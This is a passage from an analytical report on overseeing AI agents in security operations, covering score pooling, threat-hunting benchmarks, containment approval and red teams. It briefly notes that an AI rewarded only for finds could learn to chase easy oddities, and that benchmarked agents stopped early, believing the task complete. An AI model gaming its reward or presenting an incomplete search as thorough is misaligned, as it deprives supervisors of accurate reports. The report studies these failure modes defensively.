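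Suppose an investigation covers ten events, each with a suspicion score. Scores for harmless events follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an attack, the average rises to 1 for all ten events. A score of 1 is unremarkable on its own, because about one harmless event in six scores at least that high. Assume that the scores are independent and that the SOC can accept a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases.

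With separate tests, a checker looks at one event and the SOC escalates the case if any checker objects. To keep false alarms at 1% for the whole case, each checker can object to only about one harmless event in a thousand, which requires a score above 3.09. During an attack, an event scores that high only 1.8% of the time. A pooled test adds up the ten scores instead. In harmless cases, the total has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so a threshold of 2.33 × 3.16 ≈ 7.4 gives 1% false alarms. In an attack the total averages 10. The share of attacks caught is:

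- separate tests: 1 − (1 − 0.018)^10 ≈ 17%
- pooled test: the chance that the total exceeds 7.4 ≈ 80%

Both tests use the same ten events and raise the same number of false alarms. Although the checkers make no mistakes, most attacks go undetected because no checker sees a whole attack.

A better rule for combining the verdicts recovers some of the loss. The SOC could tell its checkers to object to any score above 0.78 and escalate a case only when at least six of the ten object. This would catch about 60% of attacks with the same 1% false alarm rate. But each checker would object to 22% of harmless events and miss 41% of attack events. Tsitsiklis warns that the messages that work best for the whole system may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". A supervisor who graded each verdict as right or wrong would mark down these checkers and prefer the strict ones, who together catch only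 17% of attacks.

Passing scores across the boundary works better than passing verdicts. If the checkers used a four-point scale, the SOC would catch roughly 75% of attacks. With exact scores, it could add them up and catch the full 80%. Tsitsiklis gives the general result that a sensor loses nothing if it reports how probable its observation would be under each explanation. In a SOC, an analyst might write "three times as likely in an attack as in normal work" instead of "benign". People are unlikely to estimate such ratios very accurately, but even a rough ratio gives the next analyst more information than a closed ticket.

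The arrangement of the checkers also matters. Tsitsiklis also considers sensors in a line, each passing a short message to the next, and finds that this arrangement performs poorly when there are many sensors. A case has the same structure when it passes through several analysts and each gives the next only a brief verdict.

### Knowing which events to add together

The pooled test works so well because someone has already picked out the right ten events. Its performance drops quickly if the total also includes harmless ones:

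| Events in the total | From the attack | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% |

A defender can't test every possible group of events, because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten events from a thousand. The defender needs a clue to which events belong together, such as a shared account, machine or program. In the invented intrusion, if the checkers of the login and the service account pass on perfect scores without saying how the two events are connected, nobody knows to add the scores together.

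Independence is another strong assumption, since a single server move can make several harmless events look odd. If the scores of harmless events have a correlation of 0.2, the threshold of 7.4 produces false alarms in about 8% of harmless cases instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate cuts the share of attacks caught from 80% to about 33%. Dependence also makes good separate checks much harder to design. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, notes that without independence, finding the best rules is NP-hard even for two sensors, so no known method is efficient in every case.

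A defender can sometimes tell that something is wrong without being able to say which events are responsible. Suppose a SOC scores 10,000 events in a day, and an unusually noisy attack raises the scores of 300 of them by one standard deviation each. The day's total score will be about three standard deviations above normal, so an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off about 75% of the time. But a single event would have to score about four standard deviations above normal before it was more likely than not to belong to the attack, and on average fewer than one event a day would score that high.

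The statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin proved in 2004 that, in some cases, a test can reliably detect that a set contains abnormal members even though they are too few to move the total noticeably and no method can reliably pick them out. Their test, called higher criticism, counts how many scores lie above each of many thresholds and compares the counts with what chance would produce. In such a case, a supervisor would know that the AI had probably closed some attack alerts but could not reliably tell which closures were wrong.

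### Alert correlation and provenance graphs

Network defenders have tried to solve the grouping problem for more than twenty years. Liu and colleagues trace these efforts from work on alert correlation in 2002 to later systems that reconstruct a whole attack from computer records. Alert correlation groups alerts that seem related, for example because they involve the same account or because one event would make the next possible. A provenance graph uses more detailed records. Its points represent things such as programs, files, accounts and network addresses, and its lines show which acted on which.

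With a complete graph of the invented intrusion, an analyst could start from the shortened backup period and work backwards:

1. Find the program that changed the setting and the session it ran in.
2. Follow that session to the new connection from another machine.
3. Find the service account that opened the connection.
4. Follow the account's activity back to the employee's late login.

Each line in the graph is a small factual claim, such as "this account opened this connection", and can come with its own sufficient record set. A person, or often a program, can therefore check many of the relations between pieces as separate pieces. This is probably the best answer to the problem of recombination. But somebody still has to judge the chain as a whole to decide whether the activity was malicious, because an administrator doing maintenance can produce a chain of the same shape.

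Gaps in the logs also leave gaps in the graph. In the main test cases of *APTInvestBench*, complete logs could establish 97.3% of the attack actions, records from the computers alone 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last four to eight hours of records, depending on the type, the logs could establish 65.3% of the actions. Keeping detailed records from every computer for weeks is expensive, but investigations at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied took 53 days on average, so deleting records early could easily remove evidence of how an attack began.

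Even with good logs, the number of connections is a problem. If every item in a graph connects to ten others, going back four steps brings in about 10,000 items, most of them irrelevant. Software can prune the graph, but it may remove the connection that matters. Correlating alerts has a similar problem. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day has about 50 million pairs of alerts to consider, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 would create about 5,000 false links a day. With 100 alerts a day, close to the median in Kohgadai's survey, the same rule would create about one false link every two days. Correlation is therefore much easier for a typical organisation than for a very large one.

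Chen and colleagues find both problems in earlier provenance systems. Systems that relied on expert-written rules often raised many false alarms, while later ones that learned from data gave investigators too little context or results that were too coarse. Their system, CyberProvenance, uses AI agents to build the graph, then repeats the suspected steps on an isolated test network and corrects the graph where the results disagree. With the model GPT-5.6 Terra, it averaged 0.87 on single-step attacks and 0.73 on longer ones, where most of the other systems scored between 0.42 and 0.68. Repeating a step can show that the explanation is possible, but not that the intruder did it. It also requires a test network that resembles the real one.

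AI agents seem to need a manageable amount of time and compute per investigation. GPT-6 Astra took about eight minutes per case in *APTInvestBench*, and the agent with the running draft in *DiagChain* used about 93,000 tokens, two and a half times as many as AIDA used on a single alert. A SOC could run such investigations on escalated cases, but someone has already found those cases suspicious. In the invented intrusion, triage might close all five alerts before anyone built a graph, so the SOC would also have to run at least a form of correlation that takes little compute on closed alerts.

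When an intruder uses stolen passwords, even better software may not be able to link the steps of the attack. An operating system can record which program started another, but a login record shows only whose password someone used. If the intruder stole a service account's password weeks earlier, or deliberately uses a different account for each step, the graph of linked events splits into separate fragments. An analyst then has to decide from timing, habits and knowledge of the business whether the fragments belong to the same person.

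## Threat hunting: searching where no alert has fired

If triage has closed every alert and nobody has linked the records, an intruder may stay in the network until someone goes looking. Threat hunters search without knowing whether there is anything to find, and in a healthy network most hunts should find nothing. This makes hunting awkward to supervise in pieces, because a person can check a query or a record, but the value of a hunt that finds nothing depends largely on where the hunter didn't look.

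### A hunt step by step

Hunters often go back and forth between steps, but a typical hunt has six parts. In the invented intrusion, one might go like this:

1. *Hypothesis.* The hunter picks something an intruder might be doing, such as using a service account to move between machines.
2. *Data.* The hunter chooses records that would show it, here 90 days of server logins, and makes sure that the servers actually sent them.
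3. *Query.* A search lists every service account that logged in to a machine last week for the first time in those 90 days.
4. *Reading.* The search returns 40 logins. The hunter matches 38 to a planned server move and can't explain the other two.
5. *Revision.* The hunter looks at what those two accounts did before and after. One trail leads to the shortened backup period.
6. *Stopping.* The hunter hands the case to investigators, or decides that what remains isn't worth more time.

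Suppose the hunter had instead guessed that the intruder installed malicious software that restarts with the machine. This intruder used only passwords and ordinary settings, so a well-written query over complete records would have returned nothing and the hunter would have stopped. Each step could pass a check while the intruder remained in the network.

### How much hunters write down

*An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (Maxam and Davis, 2024) reports that American federal agencies and government contractors have to hunt for threats, but most teams have no defined process for it. Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 hunters associated with the Department of Homeland Security and found that their processes varied. They recommend better planning, more automation and apprenticeships for new members. The last recommendation suggests that hunters learn a good deal by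 working beside someone experienced. Maxam and Davis leave open how to balance flexibility with formal procedure, and how to assess a hunting team's performance. Without an agreed way to assess human teams, anyone supervising an AI hunter has no established human standard to hold it to.

Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 experienced hunters for *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers*, presented at the same conference. The hunters described everyday difficulties with technology, people and organisational culture, and a reviewer reading a list of queries would see little of the last two. Neither study measures how much of a hunt is tacit, and interviews may understate it because people find it hard to describe what they do by habit. In Moosmann and colleagues' triage study, analysts often could not explain even their correct verdicts.

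Other researchers have tried to write down the procedure for threat hunting. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) splits hunting into 30 standard tasks and models how they depend on each other, which is close to supervising it in pieces. It also warns that following such procedures strictly can make it harder to adapt to unstructured logs or to zero-day threats, which exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about.

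Some evidence supports that warning. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that chose their own searches with fixed sequences of searches taken from experts' playbooks. The agents found more of the attack evidence and were better at identifying indicators of the attack, such as its addresses and domains. The researchers work for Legion Security, a security vendor, and their tests start from an alert, so the tests are not quite hunts. Still, fixed lists of searches, the easiest kind of investigation to check, seem to be worse at finding attacks than agents that choose their own.

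### Checking a search that found nothing

A human reviewer can check much of a hunt through small factual questions that have stable answers. The reviewer can read the query to see whether it matches the stated hypothesis, run it again, open any record the hunter cites, and check the hunter's explanations of the results against the company's change records. Software can confirm that each machine sent logs for the whole period.

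A reviewer will find it much harder to judge whether the hypothesis was worth testing. That depends on the company, what intruders are currently doing and what else the hunter could have done with the time. Even a good hypothesis usually turns out to be wrong, so a reviewer can't mark it down because the hunt found nothing. If a supervisor rewarded only hunts that found something, an AI could learn to look for common oddities that are easy to find.

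It is also hard to judge whether the search went far enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intruder is misusing service accounts. A hunt will find the intruder only if the relevant records exist (80%), the query covers the intruder's particular method (60%) and the hunter recognises the right row among the results (70%). If these are the chances at each stage:

- chance of finding an intruder who is there: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 34%
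- chance of an intruder after a fruitless hunt: (0.05 × 0.66) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.66) ≈ 3.4%

The hunt has lowered the estimated chance of a compromise from 5% to 3.4%, which is much less reassuring than "no evidence of compromise" sounds. More searching can lower it further, but if the records are missing in a fifth of cases, even a perfect search of the rest leaves a chance of about 1%.

The percentages are invented, and a real supervisor would have trouble estimating them. Planted attacks could help with the estimates, as they can for reviewers of closed alerts, but again only for the attack methods someone thought to plant.

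A second, independent hunt can help estimate how many traces were missed when both hunts find something. If one finds 12 traces, the other finds 10 and six are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which leaves about four that neither hunt found. If both find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it gives no estimate in the case where a supervisor most needs one.

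A supervisor could also require an AI hunter to list what it did not search, such as machines without logs, dates outside the query's range and variants of the technique that the query would miss. A person can check each item on the list, but not whether the list is complete.

### An open hunt through 100,000 records

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) directly tests AI agents on an open hunt. It uses recordings of 106 attack procedures, with the dates and names changed. Each test gives the agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no guiding questions. The agent writes database queries and must submit the exact times of malicious events.

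Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average, and no run of any model found every malicious event. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every ATT&CK tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it in any.

Results for 11 models were similar. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of events at about $18 a run, and GPT-5 found 2.24% at about $1. The agents had a general briefing on the threat and up to 50 queries. Some models stopped making progress before using all 50 queries because they had concluded the task was complete. A supervisor who received only the final report could easily mistake such a hunt for a thorough one.

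The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. Kumar is its chief executive, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Simbian argues that models need additional software around them to hunt threats well, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

A score of 3.8% may also be less bad than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged few events overall, but its average coverage was 46%, according to Black Hat MEA. Both figures can be true if a few noisy actions produce most of the malicious records. Suppose nine tactics leave ten events each and a tenth leaves 1,000. An agent that finds half of the events from each of the nine and none from the tenth averages 45% per tactic, but it has flagged only 45 of 1,090 events, or about 4%.

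As in triage, a single correct flag can be enough to start an investigation, as long as the agent doesn't bury it among false ones. Investigators would still need much of the remaining evidence to remove the intruder, but they would have a lead to follow. The share of intrusions in which an agent raises at least one credible flag would therefore measure hunting better than the share of malicious events it flags.

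Another problem is that Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, detection rules written in a widely shared format. A program that ran the same rules would presumably find most of the events, and a SOC that used them would already have alerts. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can rediscover known patterns in raw logs. Hunters are usually more interested in what the rules miss, and a benchmark for that would need a different answer key.

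### Newer models with a question or a lead

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in Simbian's tests. Cisco released the most recent comparison, Sec-ACE, on December 2, with results for 28 models. In *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), agents investigate with ordinary file and command-line tools, and their answers are checked against a key. The defensive part has 325 questions about 37 incidents. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first on this part with 76.6%, but that even the best models correctly answered only 64.3% of the questions on hunting in Windows telemetry.

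Newer models are surely better, but the rise from 3.8% to 64.3% doesn't measure how much better, because a question reveals that there is something to find and roughly what it is. In an open hunt, the agent has to come up with the question itself.

*LEGION* gives agents a lead for an open-ended search. In its main test, the agents received an alert naming, for example, one employee's email address, then searched about 600,000 events from a simulated company. A second simulated company had over two million events. With GPT-5.5, the agents' searches returned between 89% and 97% of the attack events. Tripling the number of background events in the first company lowered this share for one type of agent only from 91% to 89%, so the volume of logs seems to matter little when agents have a lead. Much of the difficulty in the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* may therefore come from lacking a lead, although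 returning a malicious record in a search is easier than flagging it correctly.

The agents did worse when the attack had no sharp anomaly. In fraud cases where an intruder sent ordinary-looking emails about invoices over several weeks, their searches returned 37–76% of the attack events. When departing employees downloaded large numbers of files with their own valid accounts, the range was 50–66%. These cases are closer to hunting because the initial lead gives the agent little help.

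Amouyal and colleagues also tested a division of work like the one in many SOCs. A coordinator assigned tasks to specialist agents for areas such as email, identity and individual computers, each with tools only for its own area. The researchers compared this arrangement with a single agent that had all the tools, using four other models. With every model, the specialists' searches returned fewer of the attack events, but their reports contained more of the attack's indicators. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of events fell from 83% to 75%, while the share of indicators rose from 79% to 100%. Specialists may be thorough within their own area but lose track of an attack when it crosses into another. The sizes of the differences are uncertain because this comparison used only one simulated victim per scenario.

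### AuditBench: four questions about a bounded set of logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a much narrower task. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios and assumes that an alert or other pointer has already led the analyst to a particular set of log lines. Anand and colleagues made 25 of the scenarios in a laboratory and took the other 26 from a public data set released by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Most of the DARPA scenarios cover 20 to 60 seconds.

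The model answers one of four questions: whether an alert is a real attack, whether someone has set up a way to keep access (persistence), whether someone has moved to another machine (lateral movement), or whether someone has stolen data (exfiltration). Many of the logs are too long for one request, so the software splits them into chunks, sends each chunk to the model in a separate request and combines the answers.

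The table adds up the results from both sets of scenarios for the two largest models. It uses a compact version of the logs with one line per action.

| Question | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 7 of 7 | 3 | 7 of 7 | 37 |
| Persistence | 5 of 9 | 3 | 8 of 9 | 42 |
| Lateral movement | 2 of 24 | 3 | 11 of 24 | 45 |
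| Real attack or not | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 harmless chunks | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 harmless chunks |

GPT-5 found every case of data theft and raised three false alarms, all from the laboratory logs, but it missed nearly all of the lateral movement. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more than GPT-5 on two of the questions but raised far more false alarms. Its perfect score for recognising real attacks means little, because it also flagged 81% of the harmless chunks. The scoring here also favours models that flag many chunks, since flagging any one chunk of an attack counts as finding it.

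Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18, the models relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". A person checking the explanation could confirm that the task exists and has that name, but still not know whether an administrator created it for a good reason. Most false alarms were not shared this widely. About 350 came from only one or two models, so requiring several different models to agree would probably remove many of them, though it might also miss some attacks.

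### The part of the hunt already done

GPT-5 flagged 2.24% of malicious events in Simbian's open hunt but found all seven data thefts in AuditBench. Splitting the work into small questions may not explain the whole difference, because the two scores measure different things. Simbian's score counts every malicious event, while AuditBench usually counts an attack as one item to find. The attacks, log formats and answer keys also differ, and only Simbian's agents had to search a database.

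Still, AuditBench had done much of a hunter's work before the model started, by choosing the computer, the period and the question. A day contains 4,320 periods of 20 seconds, so a hunter at a company with 1,000 computers has about 4.3 million to choose from each day. An attack may leave traces in many of them, but the hunter has to find at least one.

A SOC could try to avoid that choice by asking AuditBench's questions about every chunk of its logs. But nearly all chunks are harmless, so false alarms would make this impractical, at least with these models. In the DARPA scenarios, GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks as attacks. Together those chunks cover 400 seconds of activity, so at the same rate a single computer would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day. Half of the harmless scenarios show activity around another detector's false alarms, so ordinary activity might produce fewer.

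GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the data theft question in the DARPA scenarios, which looks more promising, but the logs for that question cover only eight minutes. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three false alarms per eight minutes, or 540 a day for each computer. It is good evidence that GPT-5 can answer the question once someone has found the right logs, but very weak evidence that it could search a whole network this way.

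The size of the chunks may matter too. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five laboratory thefts with chunks of 400 lines, but only two with chunks of 200 and two with chunks of 1,600. Five cases are too few to establish the best size, and results on the other questions varied less. But a short chunk can omit necessary context, and the decisive line may be easy to miss in a long one. A hunter who doesn't yet know what the attack looks like has no obvious way to choose a size.

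A fair comparison would test the same model on the same attacks in three ways: with the whole database and no question, with the whole database and the question, and with the question and only the right 20 seconds of data. The difference between the first two scores would show how much a person contributes by choosing what to ask, and the difference between the last two would show how much a person contributes by choosing where to look.

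## Approving a response while the attacker is still moving

Once a hunter or an alert finds a likely intruder, someone has to decide whether to cut off a machine or an account, often before the evidence is complete. Some security products already give people this decision as a separate piece, sending an analyst a request such as "Isolate this server?" with a summary of the evidence. Microsoft's Defender products, for example, let staff review pending actions and approve or reject them. The question is short, but a good answer depends on several facts, and one person is unlikely to know them all.

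### What staff can undo

Containment means stopping an intruder from doing further harm, usually before anyone has worked out the whole attack. Most containment actions are technically easy to reverse. Microsoft Defender, for example, has an "Undo" option that staff can use to release devices and users it has contained, but reconnecting a machine does not reverse the outage caused by disconnecting it.

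| Action | How staff undo it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Reconnect it | A few hours of the employee's work |
| Disable a service account | Re-enable it | Overnight jobs that failed in the meantime |
| Isolate a server | Reconnect it | Orders that customers placed elsewhere |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Restore a backup | Recent data, and evidence of the attack |

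Isolating a machine also preserves evidence better than the old habit of cutting its power, which erases its memory. Rob Enderle, a consultant, makes this point in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

### The odds that justify an outage

In the invented intrusion, suppose the unusual connection in step 4 leads to the server that handles customer orders, and an AI asks the analyst on duty to isolate it. The decision depends on three numbers:

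- p, the probability that the attack is real
- C, the cost of isolating the server needlessly
- L, the net loss that isolation avoids if the attack is real

Isolating the server has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the attack is real and C is the cost of a needless outage. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of p × L, where L is the loss that isolation would prevent in a real attack. Isolation is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C ÷ (L + C). If C is $50,000 and L is $2 million, the threshold is 50,000 ÷ 2,050,000, or about 2.4%.

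A 2.4% threshold still requires strong evidence. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, the evidence must be about 250 times more likely to appear in an attack than in normal work to raise the probability that high. But for cases at the threshold, 40 isolations in 41 would be needless. Financially, these cases break even, because 40 outages at $50,000 cost as much as one attack at $2 million. Managers might not accept that many needless outages, and the fortieth could cost more than the first if customers have started to leave.

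If the intruder does half the damage before anyone approves the request, L falls to $1 million and the threshold rises to 4.8%. A 3% suspicion would have justified isolating the server immediately, but after the delay, isolation is justified only if new evidence has raised the suspicion above 4.8%.

The main reason to wait is to get stronger evidence. Suppose the same delay would tell the analyst for certain whether the attack is real. Waiting would have an expected cost of p × $1 million from the damage done in the meantime, and isolating the server at once would have an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50,000. If p, the probability that the attack is real, is above 4.8%, immediate isolation is cheaper than waiting, even for a certain answer. Real investigations are less reliable than this, so the case for waiting is even weaker.

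### Three numbers held by different people

An analyst who has read the logs can estimate p. The cost of an outage depends on what the server does and what the business needs that night, which the manager responsible for orders knows best. Estimating L requires knowing what an intruder could reach from the server and whether the backups would survive, and the infrastructure staff are the most likely to have some idea of both. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, similarly argues that a safe decision requires knowing a machine's purpose, its owner, its links to other systems and the consequences of stopping it.

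Suppose the analyst correctly puts the probability of an attack at 10% and assumes that an outage would cost the usual $50,000. The probability is well above the threshold, so the analyst approves isolating the server. But the company is holding its largest sale of the year, and the manager knows that an outage would cost $500,000. That raises the threshold to 20%, so isolating the server is a mistake. The analyst was right about the probability and the manager was right about the cost, so a supervisor who checked their estimates separately would miss this failure of recombination.

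L is probably the least certain of the three. If C is $50,000, the threshold is 20% when L is $200,000 and 0.25% when L is $20 million. The approver can usually check only one of the three numbers and has to trust the other two and how someone combined all three.

A program can do the arithmetic, and staff can estimate C and L for important machines in advance, leaving only p to estimate during the attack. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, lists security professionals, platform engineers, developers, and legal or risk specialists as people who may need to help plan automated responses. They can meet during working hours, but probably not at three in the morning. The prepared figures would still be wrong on the night of the sale unless someone had updated them.

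### How fast intruders move

The harm a delay does depends on how fast the intruder moves, which several security companies have measured in their own cases. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) cover how long intruders take to reach a second machine, which CrowdStrike calls breakout time. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers how long they take to steal data. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, part of Google Cloud.

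| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to a second machine, criminal groups only | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | First access to a second machine | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
| Kutscher | First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | Median 22 seconds |
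| Kutscher | Time in the network before detection | Median 14 days |

The 72-minute figure applies to the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). It comes from more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025.

The 22 seconds is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another, which may then deploy ransomware. In 2022, the median was more than eight hours. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start work as soon as it connects. Elsewhere, Mandiant says only that a hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds. An alert about minor malware may therefore be the last warning before a serious attack, and Kutscher advises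 defenders to treat such alerts as urgent.

These companies all sell security services, and their customers and cases are not a random sample of intrusions. The average times for reaching a second machine are also of little use for judging intruders who don't need one. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without moving between machines. But if an intruder has already been in the network for 14 days, another ten minutes may make little difference, unless the intruder is about to delete backups.

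### Whether a person can approve in time

ReliaQuest also measured defenders, but its figures cover all of containment, including the wait for approval. Containment took four minutes on average with automation. A ReliaQuest executive gives an average of 16 hours without it, but the company's press release says "up to 16 hours". For 2024, ReliaQuest gave 6.3 hours without automation. The manual figure is therefore rather unstable, and ReliaQuest sells the automation it is compared with.

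Microsoft describes an automatic containment at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first detection, without human approval. It spent 102 of those seconds correlating alerts and choosing a response, and 26 carrying it out.

If a person had taken five minutes to approve the isolation, the total would have been about seven minutes. That is well under the average breakout time, but breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, while Microsoft's 128 seconds start at detection. According to one part of Microsoft's timeline, the user could have opened the file up to 53 minutes earlier. Even the automatic response would have been too late against the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's report.

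Human approval can therefore be fast enough for many attacks, but only if someone is on duty and the evidence is ready. In Prophet Security's survey, a full investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, more than twice the average breakout time. An approver with five minutes has to rely mostly on the AI's summary and may defer to it too readily.

### Who may act without asking

In May, six government agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers AI agents in general. According to TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* that organisations should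 start agents on low-risk tasks and give them more authority as security controls mature.

Isolating a server is an awkward case under this guidance because it is easy to reverse but can have a high impact. Microsoft avoids the problem by limiting automatic isolation to workstations. The isolation ends after a set time, and staff can lift it sooner. Administrators can also exclude particular users, devices or addresses from automatic action. Other vendors automate responses to stolen accounts. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) describes a product that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts.

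Microsoft says it isolates devices only on verdicts that it keeps at 99% precision, meaning 99 in 100 should be correct. That is much stricter than the 2.4% in the example. Refusing to act below a 99% probability would make sense only if a needless isolation did 99 times as much harm as a justified one might prevent. But precision is an average, so some individual isolations may be much less certain. A vendor also has to choose a setting without knowing how much harm an outage would do each customer, and customers are likely to blame it for needless outages. Precision also doesn't measure how many real attacks fall below the threshold.

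Customers may also have less say over these decisions than before. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, report that leading products for protecting individual computers increasingly act through the vendor's AI components instead of rules set by the customer. In that case, the vendor may have chosen the threshold without input from anyone who knows C.

### A written rule for automatic containment

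InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a more explicit arrangement, designed for the core of a telecom operator's 5G network. An AI agent proposes an action, and ordinary code decides whether to execute it, reject it or send it to an analyst. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system at Orange Innovation, which was still in development with a rollout under way.

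In the sample code, containment goes ahead automatically only if it meets four conditions:

- it would affect at most 0.2% of customer traffic if it went wrong
- the agent is at least 90% confident in its proposal
- staff can reverse it
- the equipment is not on a list of sensitive items

People can inspect and test this rule at leisure, which is an advantage over approving each action under pressure. But the agent that proposes the action also estimates its confidence and how much traffic is at risk. The code checks those estimates against the limits without checking whether they are accurate.

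The meaning of "confidence" could also change between agents. In the article's example, the triage agent asks the response agent to propose containment "assuming this signaling pattern is malicious". If the response agent keeps that assumption, 95% confidence means a 95% chance that the action is right *if* there is an attack. If the chance of an attack is only 30%, the chance that the action is both needed and right is about 29%, but the rule would still allow it.

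The sample rule omits L, the loss from leaving the attacker alone, so it treats a suspected theft of the whole customer database like a minor nuisance if the other numbers match. The article is also inconsistent about actions that could affect too much traffic. The text sends them to an analyst, but the sample code rejects them automatically, which could leave the intruder in place without anyone deciding to.

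### Acting first and reviewing later

The argument for acting before review is strongest for a single workstation, where a mistake does little harm and staff can correct it within minutes. Reviewers can then examine the whole case without an intruder spreading in the meantime. Microsoft told CSO Online that opting out of automatic disruption "materially increases risk". At QNET, nobody saw any further malicious activity after the isolation, but one case chosen by the vendor cannot show what would have happened without isolation.

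Small security teams may be the least able both to approve actions quickly and to configure automation safely. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that automatic isolation is most important for organisations with too few security staff. But according to the Australian guidance, SOAR platforms, which automate such responses, are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, because a poorly configured platform may isolate normal activity and disrupt services.

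An intruder can also turn automatic containment against the organisation. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested this on a simulated company with 18 users. According to CSO Online, Enriquez imitated an attack across several accounts until Defender's confidence level was high enough to trigger a response. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, and nobody could get into the network's central account system. A larger company might not lose every account this way, but the test shows how individually reasonable actions can add up to an outage.

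Automatic containment can also confuse analysts. Enriquez describes a real incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a malicious website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts mistook Defender's actions for signs that the intruder was spreading, so they called in the security leadership.

A clear record of automatic actions next to the alerts would help with that confusion. To prevent a mass lockout, an organisation could limit the total number of accounts or machines that software may contain in an hour and require human approval beyond that. The Orange sample rule checks each action separately, so ten actions that each put 0.2% of traffic at risk would pass even though together they could affect 2%. Exempting administrators' accounts would also preserve a way back in, but these are the accounts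 an intruder most wants. An intruder could also use up the hourly limit with decoys, so that every further containment would have to wait for a person.

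## Red-team reports and breach inquiries as tests of the whole defence

Tests of triage, hunting or response each cover only one part of the defence. Red teams test whether the parts work together by carrying out a whole intrusion against an organisation whose defenders usually don't know about the exercise. Some of the most detailed public accounts of these exercises come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American government bodies and infrastructure operators defend their networks.

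### What a red team can measure

A CISA assessment usually has two phases. In the first, the red team tries to get in, avoid detection and reach the organisation's most important systems. In the second, it tries to provoke a response with "measurable events", such as creating an administrator account or simulating ransomware. A few of the organisation's staff, called trusted agents, know about the exercise throughout.

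If defenders find something suspicious, the organisation can ask CISA whether the red team caused it, which is called deconfliction. These questions help show whether defenders acted on a detection, which a score for single alerts cannot show. They are imperfect evidence, because an analyst may notice something without asking. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which the red team got more direct evidence by reading the SOC's email, which showed that staff were receiving alerts about the intrusion and not responding.

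CISA's reports generally contain:

- a timeline and narrative of the intrusion, with ATT&CK labels for the techniques
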